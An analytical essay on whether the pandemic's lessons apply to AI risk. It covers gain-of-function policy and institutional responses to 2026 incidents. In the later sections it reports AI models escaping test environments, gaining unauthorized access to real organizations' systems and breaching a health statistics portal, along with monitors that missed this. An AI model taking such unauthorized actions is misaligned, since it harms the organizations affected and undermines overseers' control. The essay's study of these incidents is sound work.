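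When Dai asked whether the pandemic had changed her assessment of AI risk, Krakovna called it a minor update, because the response was only "mildly surprising" given what she already thought of institutions. This weakens her argument less than it may seem to, since evidence shifts people less when they are already fairly confident of the conclusion. Suppose a response this bad is three times as likely if institutions are generally incompetent as if they are competent. Someone who was already 80% sure of incompetence should become about 92% sure, while someone who was undecided should go from 50% to 75%. The post should therefore have been more persuasive to people who trusted institutions than to Krakovna herself.

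Little in the thread suggests that the pandemic explained how worried people were about AI. Dai recalled that the most prominent researchers had put the risk from AI at 1–10% and wondered whether recent events had changed their estimates. One commenter replied that many safety researchers had probably been above 10% as early as 2017. Another, after thinking for a minute, put the chance of unaligned AI ending civilization at around 75% and did not mention COVID-19 as a reason.

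### When the lessons carry over

In March 2022, Jan Kulveit and Gavin Leech cited Krakovna and gave four conditions under which lessons from COVID-19 could transfer to another risk, rather than asking whether the pandemic resembles slow takeoff as a whole. The crisis should unfold over weeks or years rather than seconds or hours, governments should have some role in it, the risk should be at least partly visible, and the general population should be involved in some way.

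A gradual takeoff in which governments struggle to understand events but can still regulate would meet all four. Kulveit and Leech thought the pandemic was also a useful model for when much of academia suddenly turns to a subject that only a small group had studied. The pandemic would be a much less useful model for an AI system that escapes and becomes vastly more intelligent within hours.

One reader doubted that any realistic case would qualify. He pictured a researcher having an idea and writing some code, nobody outside the laboratory noticing anything unusual, and then everyone dropping dead or waking up in utopia. A reply offered several cases that would be visible earlier. Companies might hand more and more decisions to AI, with everything speeding up but no single firm pulling decisively ahead. AI persuasion systems might destabilize politics enough to start a war between great powers,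 or a cybersecurity AI might cause a major disaster that the world reacts to.

The four conditions answer Barnett's first objection fairly well, because it doesn't matter much whether the virus arrived suddenly as long as governments had time to see it and respond. They answer his second less well, because they only require a risk to be partly visible. If AI turns out to be far more visible than the virus was, all four conditions could hold and governments could still do better than they did in 2020.

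These conditions don't answer most of Shah's argument. His point was the difference between two months and several years, but "weeks or years" covers both. The conditions also describe a crisis that the public already knows about, whereas Shah wanted people to fix the causes of misalignment before there was one. The closest evidence the pandemic offers about that earlier work is what governments did before December 2019.

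## Have warnings about AI led to action?

In October 2022, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, made a sharper version of Krakovna's argument. He argued that COVID-19 was a warning shot for biology. It killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and it should have persuaded governments to ban gain-of-function research if anything could. Only a small number of scientists wanted to do the research, often with public money, and no industry depended on it, yet governments had not banned it. Soares concluded that a warning shot from AI would not get countries to act together either, because companies have enormous sums at stake in AI and the case for expecting a catastrophe is harder to follow.

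Soares had been telling people since early 2021 to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI, and he judged that their efforts had achieved approximately nothing. He had some sympathy for the idea that sensible advisers were still too junior and would have more influence in twenty years. But he thought anyone relying on this idea had to explain why they would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

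Like Krakovna, Soares reasoned from an easier case to a harder one. Krakovna criticized a whole response, in which governments had to get many things right, whereas Soares's example, a ban, is a single decision and much easier to check. One reader asked Soares whether restrictions within the next year would change his mind, but the United States took nearly four years to impose them.

### Gain-of-function research since the pandemic

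American presidents had tried to limit this research before. The Obama administration paused funding for some of it in 2014, and the first Trump administration let funding resume in 2017, with a panel to review the riskiest experiments. Britschgi (2025) reported in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

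The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research". It also called for a new policy within 120 days and, within 180 days, a strategy for research done without federal money.

The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a policy. In July, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of life science research, had suspended funding for 40 projects, but Britschgi reported that almost none involved viruses. Some concerned bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime opponent of the research, accused the officials who handle virology grants of nullifying the order by failing to report the dangerous projects in their own portfolios.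 If he is right, a few officials weakened a presidential order even though no industry was backing the research.

The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for experiments with a substantial risk of, for example, making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent body must review borderline proposals. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on such research.

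The ban covers only federal money, which leaves a large gap. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organizations would take a new law. The 2025 order had called for any necessary legislative proposal by that November, but the 2026 policy leaves the question for a working group to explore. After the order, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson wrote in *Caring, the problem within* that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia had not reacted.

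Scientists also disagree about what the policy will do. The American Society for Microbiology objects in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy defines the banned work so broadly that it will hamper responses to future outbreaks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. It is too early to tell, because institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

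Soares's "approximately nothing" and Krakovna's later complaint that the pandemic had led to no new limits are therefore out of date. But one country cutting off its own funding after six and a half years falls far short of the global ban Soares had in mind. It also took a change of government that put people who believed such research had caused the pandemic in charge of the health agencies. A politicized dispute probably helped to produce this response, whereas Wei Dai expected politicization to block an effective response to AI. The next administration could easily reverse the cutoff, as the last few have reversed each other's rules.

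### Other risks that governments have handled

Several of Soares's readers replied that COVID-19 is only one case. A government that is incompetent at one task can still be competent at a harder one, and governments have had successes with the Y2K computer bug, chemical weapons, nuclear proliferation, and CFCs (the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer).

Most of these were easier to deal with than AI because little was lost by giving the technology up. Industry could replace CFCs with substitutes that worked about as well. Chemical weapons had failed to break the trench stalemate of the First World War, and major powers had little use for them against each other. One commenter recalled a summary of research on this question, that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them.

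Nuclear weapons are a better example for the optimists, since many states wanted them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop them spreading, and could put pressure on the smaller states that relied on them for protection. Uranium and centrifuges were also hard to get. Yudkowsky, whom another commenter quoted, accepted that the narrow supply chain for AI chips might give governments a similar point of control. But he saw a large difference, because AI would be like a bomb that produced more gold the further its owners turned it up, until at some unpredictable setting it ignited the atmosphere.

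That seems right to me about the incentives. Wain-Hobson, a virologist, reaches the same conclusion. He expects little control of AI because so much investment and vested interest is involved. The past successes show that governments can coordinate, but they give little reason to expect coordination when restraint is this expensive.

Soares's argument is weaker where it assumes that a warning shot must work through governments. Readers objected that, even without a change in government policy, one could convince more researchers to work on alignment, or persuade the leading companies to slow down or adopt particular safety techniques. One of these readers did not expect much, though, and his prediction market gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

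*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, also from 2022, used the whole pandemic to predict a middling outcome, where people neither ban advanced AI nor solve alignment perfectly but get by with partial fixes. A reader asked what happens if humanity dies in the median outcome as well as the worst one.

### Learning from weaker systems

Events since then test Krakovna's three expectations more directly, though under milder conditions than she had in mind. Slow takeoff in Christiano's sense has not happened, since it requires world output to grow by about 19% a year and the current rate is roughly 3%. Even if growth jumped to 19% now, output would not double until the end of 2030. But AI systems have already begun to cause the smaller problems that institutions are supposed to learn from.

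On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, its rival Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its own models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, and encouraged other developers to check their records. Anthropic's fuller analysis in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth case. In all four, the testers told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test connected to the real internet.

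In July, the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It also blamed two kinds of misalignment: a tendency to explain away evidence that the surroundings were real, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task. It found no attempt to hide what had happened and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

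Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models and had described them publicly, but its pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. This is very close to what Krakovna feared, because the developers had experience with the problem and still did not recognize a stronger form of it.

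There is also some support for Shah's more hopeful argument that the causes of misalignment would stay about the same as systems became more powerful. Anthropic does not think these incidents represent a new kind of misalignment, though nobody traced them to a single root cause. Its remedies seem to have helped somewhat. When researchers re-created a situation like the ones in the incidents, Claude Mythos 5, which was responsible for the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the re-creation really was a simulation.

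Learning from small failures also depends on noticing them. Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, seven months after it happened, while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. It also tested new monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

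The evidence on Krakovna's first expectation is mixed. Developers are learning from weaker systems and have published a lot of what they learned, but they learned it after those systems had attacked real targets.

### Acting on warning signs

Governments can only act on warnings that reach them. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in parliament to describe what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed a government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the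 breach until nine days after the email was sent.

The government therefore learned of the breach 84 days late. In early 2020, governments that relied on case counts were about nine days behind the epidemic, and a virus eventually fills hospitals whether or not anybody reports it. Nobody in Australia had detected this breach. (Governments do find some problems themselves. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.)

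The Australian agent did little damage. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), the government says the agent accessed no personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive" but called the incident "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards". The government announced its response on 10 November, two months after OpenAI's email. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes plans for compulsory reporting and a new regulator, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that there would be "significant penalties".

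That is a stronger reaction than one would expect from the pandemic. Martin thought people would react strongly once a danger was obvious, but here a government reacted to a minor incident. Still, it has only announced plans, with legislation expected in 2027, and many pandemic plans were never carried out.

Companies can change their practices without waiting for a new law. By September 2026, Anthropic had added tests for the behaviour behind its incidents, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution. It had also tightened its monitoring, hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to records and employees. ABC News reported that OpenAI had announced a framework for tracking,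 investigating and disclosing misalignment. These steps support the readers who told Soares that warnings could prompt companies to act directly. But Anthropic says much work remains and thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

The European Union had prepared before any of these incidents by passing its AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

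The law may not fit the problem. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market, and Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests of the kind it runs before release. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but these tests were supposed to be simulations. If the exemption covers them, Europe will have made a mistake like Britain's with its influenza plan, by preparing seriously for a somewhat different danger.

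International coordination is harder for any one institution to bring about. Anthropic supports pacing the development of the most advanced AI in a coordinated, verifiable way, because safety research needs time to keep up. That would take agreement among competitors, and probably among governments.

Krakovna's second expectation also has a mixed record. She was too pessimistic if she expected warnings about AI to be neglected as pandemic warnings were, since several institutions responded within months to incidents that did limited harm. But she thought success would depend on large-scale coordination. A company can improve its own tests but cannot make a competitor do the same, and the developers themselves are still calling for coordination.

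### Reaching a consensus

Surveys in the United States have repeatedly found more concern about AI than enthusiasm for it. This is in tension with Krakovna's expectation that people would keep calling the risk overblown until it was too late. She also thought that those who wanted early action would look panicked, but it is hard to argue that expressing concern is still embarrassing. In September 2026, according to ABC News, the heads of major AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, pleaded with the United Nations to regulate the technology they were building.

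But people who are concerned about AI may not agree on what to do about it. They may be thinking of jobs or privacy rather than catastrophe, and telling a pollster they are worried commits them to nothing. They also may not believe that general AI is imminent, so their concern doesn't refute the "no fire alarm" hypothesis. It fits Krakovna's comments under the post better than the post itself. In the comments, she expected that for years a growing share of people would take the risks seriously without a consensus forming.

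Experts who take AI seriously still disagree about how quickly institutions will have to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They think how fast AI affects society will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations change, and recommend making society more resilient to AI risks. Soares would probably reply that resilience would not help against a system that can kill everyone.

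The American surveys suggest that people are more worried than Krakovna expected, but they do not show the consensus she thought would come late. A government that wanted to act on this concern could cite the surveys to support strengthening hospitals and computer networks, or to support stopping the development of more powerful models.
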